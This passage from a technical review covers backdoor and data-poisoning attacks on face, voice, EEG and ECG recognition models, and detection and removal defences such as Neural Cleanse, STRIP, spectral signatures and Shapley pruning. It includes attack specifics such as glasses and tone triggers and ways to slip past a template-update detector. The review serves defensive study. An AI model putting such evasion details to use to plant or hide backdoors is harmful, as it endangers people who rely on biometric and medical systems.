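Genuine updates can also point in similar directions, for instance after a user grows a beard. The researchers therefore tested the detector on 1.13 million genuine updates, arranged in sequences in which the user had a similar age, head position, beard or glasses. Its EER was between 5.4% and 7.9% across the three networks. For sequences with glasses it was 11.3% to 14.6%, so the detector would flag roughly one in eight of those genuine updates. A false alarm stops the template from adapting to the user but does not lock them out.

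With the threshold set at the equal error rate (EER), the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second fake. At that point, the system still accepted the attacker's undisguised face less than 6% of the time. The detection rate is higher than the EER suggests, since a detector that misses 5% to 8% of poisoned pairs should miss about the same share of attacks after a single pair. The first two fakes may line up better than later ones, but the paper doesn't give separate rates.

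Nobody in the study tried to evade the detector. Taking smaller steps would not help, because the cosine does not depend on step length, though it would help against an older defence by Biggio's group, which discards updates that quickly move the template outside a fixed region. The attacker could evade the cosine test by placing fakes alternately 45 degrees to the left and right of the direct line. In the two-dimensional example, this reduces the cosine to zero and raises the number of fakes needed only from 20 to 29. Coloured glasses may not give the attacker enough control to place fakes this way with a real face.

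An attacker could also avoid consecutive fakes by submitting only one between the owner's logins. Each genuine sample would then move the template back toward the owner. If the owner's samples all lie at the original template, the template stops moving about 1 unit from there, and the attacker 3 units away is never accepted. But with the distances estimated for ResNet-50, the attack would still succeed, after 18 fakes instead of eight. Comparing each update with several earlier ones would make this attack harder.

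Attacks are also harder to detect in systems that compare a login with the nearest sample, because a single fake is often enough to succeed and the detector needs two to raise an alarm. The attacker's later logins would also enter the template from one direction, but they would trigger an alarm only if two came in a row.

### Backdoors in face recognition networks

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed early on that adding a few mislabelled photographs to the training data can plant a backdoor in a face recognition network. Their attacker does not know the network or the rest of the training data, and could be an employee who helps collect that data.

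One simple attack on a face-recognition network added five variants of one person's photograph, labelled with another person's name, to about 600,000 training images. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the network identified every new variant of that photograph as the other person. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network.

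Glasses are a more flexible trigger because anyone can wear them. With 57 poisoned images, medium-sized glasses drawn onto the faces succeeded around 90% of the time. The researchers then drew the glasses at 20% opacity in the training images but kept them fully visible in the test. Purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 images, but large black frames succeeded only 7% of the time. With 577 images, every pattern they tried exceeded 90%. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor.

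The 57 poisoned images made up only 0.01% of the training set but a much larger share of the photographs labeled with the target's name. The training set averaged about 470 images for each of about 1,280 people, so 57 extra images would be about 11% of an average person's total. The network also trained on the same number of images per person in every pass, which kept people with more images from diluting the effect of the poisoned ones.

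To test real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles. They tested each person in turn, using the 20 photographs of the other four and some digitally edited images as poison. With 40 poisoned images in total, the attack with sunglasses worked from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed from some angles with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned images they worked from at least one angle for each person.

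Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested several physical objects as triggers, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. At a poisoning rate of 25%, success rates across three networks were 94% to 100% for sunglasses, 98% to 99% for a bandana, 96% to 100% for coloured stickers, 95% to 99% for two temporary tattoos and 81% to 98% for white tape. Clip-on earrings reached only 58% to 85%, and lowered accuracy on one network from 100% to 63%. The researchers found that the networks rely on the centre of the face and very little on its edge, where earrings hang.

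The 25% poisoning rate is far higher than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the dataset was tiny, with about 140 poisoned training images and 430 clean ones. The success rates also include photographs of the target person, since unpoisoned models scored 10% with ten people to choose from.

Triggers have since become less conspicuous. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attack that uses subtle makeup. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for narrowing down which object activates the backdoor in a suspect network. The method's top five guesses included the true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) targets the separate check that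 the camera is capturing a live person and not a photograph, an area where research is still limited.

### Voices that the network has never heard

Chen's and Wenger's networks classify each input as one of the people in their training data, so an attacker can link a trigger to a victim's label. Most voice authentication systems, and many face systems, instead compare embeddings with templates of people who enrol after training. The victim is then not in the training data, so the attacker has no label to link to the trigger.

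*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li et al., 2020) first tried one trigger for all speakers in the training set. Training separates the embeddings of different speakers, but a shared trigger pulls them together. In three of four tests, the trigger had little effect. In the fourth, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate (EER) rose from 12.0% to 21.1% because the network distinguished speakers less accurately.

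The attacker sorts the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices and gives each group its own trigger, a quiet tone at a particular frequency. A new user's voice probably resembles one of the groups, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn and succeeds if the system accepts any of them. The poisoning rate was 15%, and the attacker could edit the whole training set. TIMIT contains clean studio recordings, and VoxCeleb contains speech from online videos.

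| Network and data | EER, clean | EER, poisoned | Success, clean network | Success, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 5.3% | 2.5% | 63.5% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 45.0% |

The measurements on clean networks show that the backdoor caused nearly all the successes. But a system that locks after five failed attempts would stop many attacks before the attacker played all 20 tones.

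*MASTERKEY* (2023) aims for one trigger that opens any account, including those of people outside the training data. The trigger sounds like normal speech, and the researchers designed it to account for physical distortion. They tested it on 310 unseen targets with each of 53 poisoned models, and also over a cable, through the air and over a telephone network. They conclude that the attack is feasible in practice.

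In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicking sounds as triggers, which can occur anywhere in a recording. When the task was to identify speakers from the training data, they targeted up to 50 speakers at once, with success rates of up to 95.04%. Quieter clicks worked less well. To attack a person outside the training data, they targeted the most similar speaker in it. This succeeded up to 90% of the time, but only when the two voices were very similar, so users with unusual voices would be less vulnerable to the attack.

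Triggers that change the voice itself have higher reported success rates. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites rates of up to 98.9% for emotional speech and 99.94% for converted voices when 1% of the training data is poisoned. *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026) reports using a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. After fine-tuning with as little as two minutes of that person's speech, the voice activated the backdoor in two speech-to-text models 90.2% and 97.0% of the time, with false activations in 1.7% and 0% of cases. These models only transcribe speech, so the attack shows that a network can learn an identity as a trigger even when its task isn't to identify people.

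### Identification by brain waves or heartbeat

None of the studies found for this report plants a backdoor in an EEG identification system, and the ECG attacks described earlier targeted diagnosis, not identification. According to *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025), security tests of brainwave authentication typically assume a much simpler attack, in which the attacker presents their own unaltered brain waves and hopes the system accepts them.

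Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, study a more capable attacker who uses evasion rather than poisoning. The attacker alters an existing EEG recording, which need not come from the victim, and learns from the system's decisions which alterations work. The study is useful here because it describes in detail a system that someone could poison.

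For each trial, the system calculates the covariance between electrodes and converts it into a vector of length 1. A user's template is the average of these vectors. The conversion is a fixed formula, not a shared network, so an attacker can poison only the templates. If a system used a neural network such as EEGNet to extract features, an attacker could poison both the network and the templates, and a pulse like the one Meng and colleagues used might serve as a trigger. As in speaker recognition, the attack on the network would be harder because users enrol after training.

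Tapal and Bagley's templates stay fixed after enrolment. But brain waves change between sessions, so developers have a strong reason to update templates, and a template that averages in accepted samples would be open to the attack of Biggio and colleagues. High error rates would make the attack easier. The EER was 7% to 15% when people watched flashing images or imagined movements, and 31% to 50% when they rested, compared with at most 3% for the face systems above. With resting signals, impostors often get in without any attack. If such a system also updated its templates, each impostor it accepted would corrupt the victim's template, even if no one intended to poison it.

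## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained model, or in the inputs that arrive during use. A developer who downloads an EEG dataset can check all three. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't see its training data, and someone who uses a model over a network can check only the inputs. The biometric detector that compares successive template updates works only on systems that keep learning from their users, so most biosignal models need other methods.

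### Averaging trials

The simplest check on a dataset is to average many trials that have the same label. Activity that varies from trial to trial cancels out, while a waveform that occurs at the same moment in every trial remains. Neuroscientists isolate the P300 this way. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ trials contains a pulse of height $a$, and the rest of the signal behaves like noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the average, the pulse has height $\varepsilon a$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so their ratio is

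$$\frac{\varepsilon\,a\sqrt n}{\sigma}.$$

With 2,500 trials, a tenth of them poisoned, and a pulse of 0.3 standard deviations, the ratio is 1.5 at each time point. A 1.3-second trial has about 17 time points with a pulse, and combining them raises the ratio to about 6 if their noise is independent. Noise in real EEG is correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

The brain's own responses also remain after averaging, so the defender has to compare the average with one from trusted recordings, or compare the contributors' recordings and look for a waveform that repeats at a fixed interval in only some of them.

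This check relies on the trigger starting at the same point in every poisoned trial, but Meng and colleagues used random phases of up to 0.8 of a period. With a duty cycle of 10%, at most an eighth of the poisoned trials have a pulse at any given moment. The average therefore has a broad bump an eighth as high as the original peak, and the defender would need 64 times as many trials to see it equally clearly at a single time point.

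Averaging the trials' power spectra, as described earlier, avoids this problem. Neither kind of average would easily expose *Professor X*. Its altered waves keep each trial's phases, so they cancel as ordinary waves do when the trials themselves are averaged, and its amplitudes stay within the normal range. But blending makes those amplitudes cluster unusually tightly, so a defender who suspected this kind of trigger could look for frequencies at which a contributor's amplitudes vary too little.

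### Spectral signatures

A trigger that is faint in the raw signal may be prominent inside a network that has learned to respond to it. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find poisoned samples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each sample's features, the values that the network calculates shortly before its output. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure, the defender then averages the features of all samples with the same label and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most. With $R(x_i)$ for the features of sample $i$ and $\bar R$ for their average, each sample's score is

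$$s_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)^{\top}v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores, for example the top 15% for each label, and retrains the network. In image experiments, Tran and colleagues removed many, and often all, of the poisoned samples. After retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The method assumes that poisoned samples lie far enough from clean samples with the same label. If poisoned samples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of that label's samples and their features are shifted by a distance $\Delta$, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in the direction of the shift. With a shift of 5 units, the added variance is 1.19 at a share of 5%, but only 0.25 at 1%. If the features naturally vary more than this in some other direction, $v$ will align with that direction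 and the method will miss the poison.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports such a failure. Its poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger, and their features lie close to those of the target class. The researchers told the detector which class contained the poison and let it flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, and almost half in one pair. Flagging the same share of images at random, 15%, would have found about 15 poisoned ones, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have been more typical of their class, by this measure, than the clean ones. The researchers who ran the test also designed the attack, but a badly chosen threshold would not easily explain a result worse than chance.

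### Differences between people

EEG features also vary from person to person, which a detector can mistake for poisoning. Suppose 1,000 trials with the same label come from ten people, 100 from each. A trigger shifts the features of 50 trials by 5 units in one direction. One honest volunteer, whose electrode cap sat slightly too far back, has features shifted by 5 units in another direction. The poison adds 1.19 to the variance and the volunteer adds $0.1\times0.9\times5^2=2.25$, so the direction of greatest variance separates the volunteer from everyone else. If the defender removes the 150 trials with the highest scores, they discard nearly all of the volunteer's 100 trials but only about three of the poisoned ones.

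Averaging has a similar weakness, because a regular waveform that other contributors lack may come from strong electrical interference in the recording room or from a patient's unusual rhythm.

Comparing trials only with others from the same person solves the problem of the badly placed cap, and aligning each person's covariance removes part of the difference between people beforehand. But this can also hide a dishonest volunteer's poisoned trials. In the 2020 motor-imagery experiment, every trial from one person contained the pulse. Subtracting that person's average features would remove most of the shift the pulse caused, and no trial would stand out from the person's others. A defender would have to compare trials both within and between people, and then decide whether an unusual person is an attacker.

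### Debugging with a few trusted trials

A defender who can verify a few labels can use the mathematics of machine teaching to find errors. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents DUTI, a method that reverses the poisoner's aim by searching for the smallest change to the training labels that makes the model agree with verified examples.

DUTI needs the $n$ training samples, a much smaller number $m$ of trusted ones $(\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i)$, and the learning algorithm. Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so DUTI lets a label be divided among classes. With $q_{ij}$ for the share of sample $i$'s label that goes to class $j$, it solves

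$$\min_q\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\ell(\theta;\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j q_{ij}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,j)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-q_{i,y_i}\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the model that the learner fits to the training data with labels $q$. The first term penalises errors on the trusted samples, each weighted by the expert's confidence $c_i$. The second penalises new labels that the fitted model doesn't reproduce, and the third penalises departures from the original labels. As in Mei and Zhu's attack, an optimality condition replaces the learner's problem, and the solver follows the gradient.

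The second term matters because trusted samples alone rarely show which records are wrong. Suppose someone changed one of ten heart-rate readings from 70 to 90, raising the average to 72, and a trusted measurement gives 70. Subtracting 20 from any reading would restore the average, but only lowering the 90 makes the readings agree with one another.

DUTI flags a sample when its most probable class differs from its original label. It begins with the largest $\gamma$ at which any label starts to change, then halves $\gamma$ repeatedly until it has flagged more samples than the expert is willing to check. The expert sees the samples in the order they were flagged and makes the final decision.

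Zhang and colleagues tested this on three real datasets with simulated errors.

| | Training samples | Wrong labels | Trusted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 340 | 96 (28%) | 40 |
| Income records | 1,000 | 218 (22%) | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 (33%) | 160 |

DUTI generally found the errors more accurately than three other methods, though its lead was small when the task was only to spot wrong digit labels. It also suggested the right digit for more than half of the wrong labels within its first 200 flags. In the loan and income data, a label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a classifier trained on older applicants or on men, so nobody had verified these errors independently. All three datasets had a far higher share of wrong labels than the 5% typical of EEG attacks, and the digit test used two trusted samples for every five training samples.

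A smaller experiment shows more clearly how a few trusted samples can help detect errors that aren't close to them. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 points from a sine curve and turned one peak, containing 24 points, upside down. With three trusted points on one side of the peak, DUTI flagged errors across the whole peak, while two simpler methods flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed about half.

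Backdoors are much harder to detect with DUTI, because a backdoored model already classifies ordinary trials correctly. Its predictions will match the labels of trusted trials without the trigger about as often as a clean model's would, so those trials give DUTI no basis for changing the poisoned labels. Zhang and colleagues state that trusted samples must be informative, and give an example in which two correctly labelled samples reveal nothing about a systematic error. For a backdoor, an informative sample would contain the trigger and have its true label. A defender who suspects a pulse could add various kinds of interference to verified trials, but would have to guess something close to the real trigger.

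DUTI also changes only labels, so it can't identify the poison in a clean-label attack such as *Professor X*. Zhang and colleagues say the framework extends easily to errors in the features, but they didn't test this.

The method's other requirements fit EEG poorly. A specialist can't verify an imagined movement by looking at the trace, so trusted trials have to come from a supervised recording session. If that session involves a new person, the model may misclassify the trials because its training data included no similar brain. Zhang and colleagues show that DUTI flags correctly labeled samples in this case and in two others, when the model is too simple for the task and when it overfits noisy data. DUTI also requires a learner with a single best solution, which rules out EEGNet, and the 2018 implementation could handle only thousands of training samples.

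### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs the trained model and some clean inputs but no training data. For each class $y$, the defender looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $M$, with entries between 0 and 1, that turn clean inputs into that class:

$$\min_{M,p}\;\sum_i \ell\big(f\big((1-M)\odot x_i+M\odot p\big),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{e,t}M_{e,t}.$$

The mask determines how much of the input the pattern replaces at electrode $e$ and time $t$, and the last term keeps the mask small. In a clean image classifier, a pattern has to cover much of the picture to make the model assign every image to one class. In a backdoored model, a smaller pattern is enough, so the mask for the target class is unusually small.

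To decide what counts as unusual, the defender compares the mask sizes $S_y$ across classes. The anomaly index is

$$I_y=\frac{\lvert S_y-\mathrm{median}(S)\rvert}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The defender suspects a backdoor if a class has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

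This rule needs many classes, and biosignal models often have few. With two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The rule therefore can't let Neural Cleanse flag a two-class P300 or error-response model, however small the trigger. With three classes, Neural Cleanse flags a model when the gap between the smallest and middle masks is at least three times the gap between the middle and largest. If the three mask sizes were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, it would flag about a quarter of clean models.

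Spreading the trigger across the signal undermines the assumption that the mask is small. An epilepsy trial in the *Professor X* experiments has 23 electrodes and 256 time points, or 5,888 values. Changing a wave's amplitude alters the signal throughout the trial, so doing this on half of the electrodes affects about 3,000 values. A pulse with a 10% duty cycle affects only about 590 values, even when applied to all electrodes.

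*Professor X* also breaks two other assumptions. The change it makes to each trial depends on that trial's phases, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it exactly. It also has a trigger for every class, so even if all the masks shrank, none would stand out.

### Mixing incoming trials

STRIP, also from 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender adds each incoming trial $x$ to a number $N$ of clean trials $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and calculates how uncertain the model's predictions are on average:

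$$H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_j f_j(x+x_n)\log_2 f_j(x+x_n),$$

where $f_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. A mixture of two ordinary trials should confuse the model. With four classes, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an entropy of 1.85 bits out of a possible 2. If the incoming trial contains a trigger that survives mixing, the model may put 97% on the target class every time and 1% on each of the others, for an entropy of 0.24. The defender measures the entropy of clean trials first and rejects any new trial that falls below a threshold chosen from them. STRIP needs the model's probabilities but not its parameters.

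A pulse should survive mixing fairly well. Adding a second trial of similar strength raises the background by a factor of about 1.4 and leaves the pulse unchanged, and poisoned models respond to pulses of various amplitudes. A trigger made of particular amplitudes is easier to disrupt. If the triggered trial has a 6-microvolt wave and the clean trial has a 10-microvolt wave at the same frequency, their sum can have any amplitude from 4 to 16 microvolts, depending on how the peaks line up. This happens at every altered electrode and frequency, so the trigger's pattern largely disappears. The model's prediction becomes uncertain, and STRIP treats the trial as clean.

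### *Professor X* against three detectors

Liu and colleagues tried spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and STRIP on their own attack, using the emotion, motor-imagery and epilepsy datasets.

| Detector | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5,000 clean and 500 triggered trials | No clear separation between their scores |
| Neural Cleanse | Clean and backdoored versions of three networks | The backdoored models pass; reconstructed triggers look much like those from clean models |
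| STRIP | Clean and triggered trials, EEGNet only | Similar distributions of entropy |

These results match what the assumptions predict, but they appear mostly as plots, without detection or false-alarm rates. A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't report testing the same detectors on a simple EEG trigger, such as a pulse. If the detectors also missed that trigger, the problem would be the use of image methods on EEG, and evading them would be weak evidence that *Professor X* is hard to detect.

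Another problem is that the spectral-signature test compares samples with the same label, but the 5,000 clean trials must have come from at least two classes because the motor-imagery dataset has only 2,592 trials per class. If Liu and colleagues calculated the scores on this mixture, the leading direction could have reflected the difference between imagined movements, which would hide almost any trigger.

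They also describe Neural Cleanse in two incompatible ways. In one place they treat a very small reconstructed trigger as suspicious, as in the original method, and in another they say the anomaly index rises with the trigger's size. This may only be a slip in the description, but the text doesn't make clear which rule they applied. With three or four classes, the index is a weak test under either rule.

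It's unclear whether anyone outside the team has repeated the tests. Both the attack and the detectors could have been stronger, since Liu and colleagues didn't optimise the attack to avoid detection and the detectors weren't adjusted for EEG.

Some detectors made for EEG target evasion attacks. Chen and Wu (2022) compared several in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, using two datasets and three convolutional networks. The detectors could find both white-box and black-box attacks, and white-box attacks were easier to detect. It is uncertain whether such detectors would also work on backdoors. An evasion attack pushes a trial into a region the model has not learned, but a backdoored model encountered the trigger many times during training, so a triggered trial may resemble its training data.

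### How researchers test defences

The weaknesses of the *Professor X* tests are common in the field. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček, Koffas and colleagues, November 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet. Most tests used simple visible patches and false labels. Clean-label attacks were rare, and almost no one tested against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

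Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. They report that how well defences performed varied greatly with the setup, and that they did substantially worse than published claims on harder data and against stealthier attacks.

*Professor X* uses correct labels and a faint, widely spread trigger, a kind of attack that defence researchers have tested least, so its success against three older detectors is plausible. A pulse with false labels may not evade these detectors, because it is closer to the attacks they were built for. A high detection rate on image patches is also weak evidence that a method would find a pulse in EEG, where there are few classes and the classifier is often wrong.

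The review also found that nearly 60% of defences work on a model after training, 33% change the training itself, and fewer than 5% act before training. The shortage of the last kind is unfortunate for biosignals, where a developer who downloads a dataset would most like to check it before using it.

Few of the papers reported running time or memory use. STRIP runs the model many times for every incoming trial, which a hospital server could handle more easily than a battery-powered heart monitor.

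### Rare poison and false alarms

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when poisoned trials are rare. If 100 of a dataset's 10,000 trials are poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned trials and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag 90 poisoned trials and 495 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
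| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged trials are poisoned. With 500 poisoned trials, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 475 clean ones, so about half of the flagged trials would be poisoned.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged trials. Deleting all 585 flagged trials removes 5% of the clean data and leaves 10 poisoned trials among 9,415, about 0.1%. That may be too few for a working backdoor, although no EEG study described so far has tested a rate that low. Asking a specialist to review the flagged trials would be slow for ECG and mostly pointless for EEG of imagined movements. Accusing a contributor because of one flagged trial would usually be a mistake.

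A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs raises false alarms during use even if nobody attacks. At that rate, a brain-computer interface that classifies one trial per second would reject about 180 clean trials an hour, and a heart monitor that checks 110,000 beats a day would flag 5,500 of them.

The calculation also treats all clean trials alike, but differences between people make false alarms cluster. If the 10,000 trials came equally from ten people and all 495 false alarms were in one person's trials, the defender would delete about half of that person's data. The model might then work less well for anyone with similar signals, and an overall false-alarm rate of 5% would not show why. A useful test of a biosignal detector would therefore report false alarms for each person.

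## Preventing and removing backdoors

Developers who cannot reliably find poisoned trials can still limit how many reach the model. If a backdoor forms anyway, they can try to remove it, or train several models so that the clean ones can outvote the corrupted ones.

### Controlling the data

For borrowed datasets, Bagley and colleagues recommend tracking where the recordings came from, verifying the files cryptographically, controlling who can access them, and auditing them continuously before training. They take these measures from general security practice and do not test them on biosignals. The table adds two measures that follow from the attacks described earlier.

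| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Changes made after signing, such as malware editing files on a server | Poison already present when the publisher signed |
| Record of provenance | Reuse of data from a source already known to be dishonest | A dishonest source that nobody suspects, or false entries in the record |
| Limit on trials per contributor | One volunteer supplying a large share of the data | Several people working together, or one person using several names |
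| Supervised calibration | Tampering with the trials used to tune or recalibrate a model | A backdoor in the borrowed data or the pre-trained model |

A digital signature protects data better the earlier it is applied. If an ECG monitor signs each recording as it is made, malware on the hospital's server can't alter the file without invalidating the signature. If the hospital signs only the finished dataset, the malware may already have altered the recordings.

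Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers an attack. Bagley and colleagues warn that false records in a stored dataset look as legitimate as the data around them and can spread into later models for months or years. If a developer knows who recorded each trial and which models used it, they can remove every trial from the dishonest source and retrain the affected models.

Limiting each contributor to the same number of trials works well only when there are many contributors. With nine people, each supplies 11% of the data, more than the 5% that most EEG attacks used. That share falls to 5% with 20 people and 1% with 100, but a 1% poisoning rate was enough for the pulse attack on P300 data. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned trials rather than their share, adding more honest people won't help. Bagley and colleagues advise developers to assume that success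 depends on the number in large neural-data models until someone shows otherwise. Developers would then have to limit each contributor to a small number of trials, which also means collecting less data from every honest volunteer.

Supervised calibration gives the developer trials that no outsider could have altered. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, retraining on such trials weakened the backdoor but often left it working. Calibration sessions also take up the user's time, which transfer learning is meant to save.

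### Filtering and resampling

Nearly every EEG pipeline filters the signal, and many lower its sampling rate. Either step removes a trigger that lies entirely in the discarded frequencies. A trigger that lies partly in the remaining frequencies can survive, because the model trains on the filtered data and learns whatever is left of the trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the *Professor X* attack, which alters the strength of selected frequencies. The table gives the attack success rate against EEGNet. Chance is 33.3% on the emotion data and 25% on the other two datasets.

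| Treatment of the data | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Filter at 20 Hz, apparently removing lower frequencies | 82.9% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| Filter removing frequencies above 30 Hz | 89.2% | 100.0% | 85.6% |
| Lower sampling rate, apparently by a quarter | 90.8% | 100.0% | 81.8% |

The largest drop was less than 13 points, on the epilepsy data. On the emotion data, the 30 Hz filter did more harm to the user than to the attacker: accuracy on ordinary trials fell from 53.5% to 46.3%, while attack success rose slightly. (The paper also prints an average of 92.0% for the three treatments on epilepsy data, but the individual figures average 86.3%.)

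The attack survived because its reward function favours frequencies that are far apart. For example, if an attacker alters ten frequencies spread evenly between 1 and 100 Hz, about three are below 30 Hz and pass the filter. When Liu and colleagues removed this part of the reward, the search could concentrate on high frequencies. The 30 Hz filter then reduced the success rate from 85.9% on the emotion data and 100% on the motor-imagery data to exactly chance. Lowering the sampling rate had little effect on this version, probably because many frequencies above 30 Hz remained.

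The epilepsy results for the same version don't help to judge the filter. The attack was at chance before any treatment but reached 86.4% after the 20 Hz filter, so the untreated run may have failed.

Filtering is therefore a useful defence against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Developers should keep only the frequencies that the task needs, but an attacker who knows those frequencies can put the trigger in them. A developer could also remove each frequency of the standard pulse, but one of them, 10 Hz, lies within a brain rhythm that motor-imagery systems rely on. The attacker can also avoid these filters by changing the pulse's period.

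### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Someone who receives a finished model can't clean its training data but may be able to repair the model. The simplest repair is fine-tuning on clean trials. This may do little to remove the backdoor, because clean trials don't contain the trigger and the model already classifies most of them correctly.

In fine-pruning, a method from 2018, the defender runs clean trials through the network, gradually removes the units that respond least, and then fine-tunes the rest. A unit that hardly responds to clean trials may serve only to recognise the trigger.

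Liu and colleagues found that pruning had little effect on *Professor X* until they had removed about 70% of the units. Its trigger consists of frequency content from real EEG, so the units that respond to it probably also respond to ordinary trials. Wang and colleagues designed their ECG backdoor to resist pruning by using units that the model needs for its accuracy.

### Shapley pruning

*Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the attack. It is the only backdoor-removal method found for this report that was designed specifically for EEG. The study appeared online in October 2025 and in a journal issue in February 2026.

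The estimate uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The "players" are units of the network, and the "winnings" $v(S)$ are the attack success rate when only the units in the set $S$ are active. With $N$ for the set of all units, the value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

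A unit's Shapley value is the average increase in attack success from adding that unit, taken over every order in which the units could be added. Suppose a network has only units A and B. The attack succeeds 60% of the time with A alone, 10% with B alone, 90% with both and 0% with neither. A adds 60 percentage points if it is added first and 80 if it is added second, so its value is 70. B adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The defender would prune A because it has the higher value.

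The number of combinations doubles with each additional unit, so an exact calculation is impossible for most networks. Li and colleagues instead divide the network into 4 regions, and separately into 16 smaller ones, and treat each region as a single player. That leaves 16 combinations at the coarse scale and 65,536 at the fine one. They then score each connection weight $w$ by multiplying it by the values of the two regions that contain it:

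$$w^{\phi}=\phi_{\text{region}}\;\phi_{\text{sub-region}}\;w .$$

Within a small region, the scores therefore differ only because the weights differ. The method finds the part of the network that matters to the attack, then relies on the assumption that the largest weights there matter most.

The defender removes the highest-scoring weights, holds them at zero and fine-tunes the others. A cost then determines whether to stop:

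$$J=L+0.6\,\lvert \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pruned}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{tuned}}\rvert+0.4\,\lvert \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{pruned}}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{tuned}}\rvert .$$

Here $L$ is the fine-tuned model's error, ASR is the attack success rate and ACC is clean accuracy. If $J$ is above 0.2, the defender prunes more weights and tries again. Oddly, $J$ measures only how much fine-tuning changes the two rates. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time both before and after fine-tuning would add nothing to $J$, while a recovery in clean accuracy would increase it. Any reduction in attack success has to come from the choice of which weights to prune.

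Li and colleagues used three public motor-imagery datasets and four networks: EEGNet, EEGInception, DeepConvNet and ShallowConvNet. They tested three attacks: Meng and colleagues' pulse attack, an EEG version of an early image attack called BadNets, and Spatialspectral-Backdoor, which members of the same team designed. The table gives the range across the four networks in the main experiment.

| Dataset | People | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
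|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCI-III-IVb | 1 | 84–90% | 68–86% | 92–95% | 5–9% |
| BCI-III-IVa | 5 | 82–88% | 80–89% | 92–97% | 6–8% |
| BCI-IV-1a | 7 | 82–92% | 79–84% | 96–98% | 6–9% |

Clean accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, but EEGNet gained 1.3 points on one dataset and ShallowConvNet lost 16.8 on another. With two newer pruning methods designed for other kinds of data, the attack still succeeded about 30% to 44% of the time.

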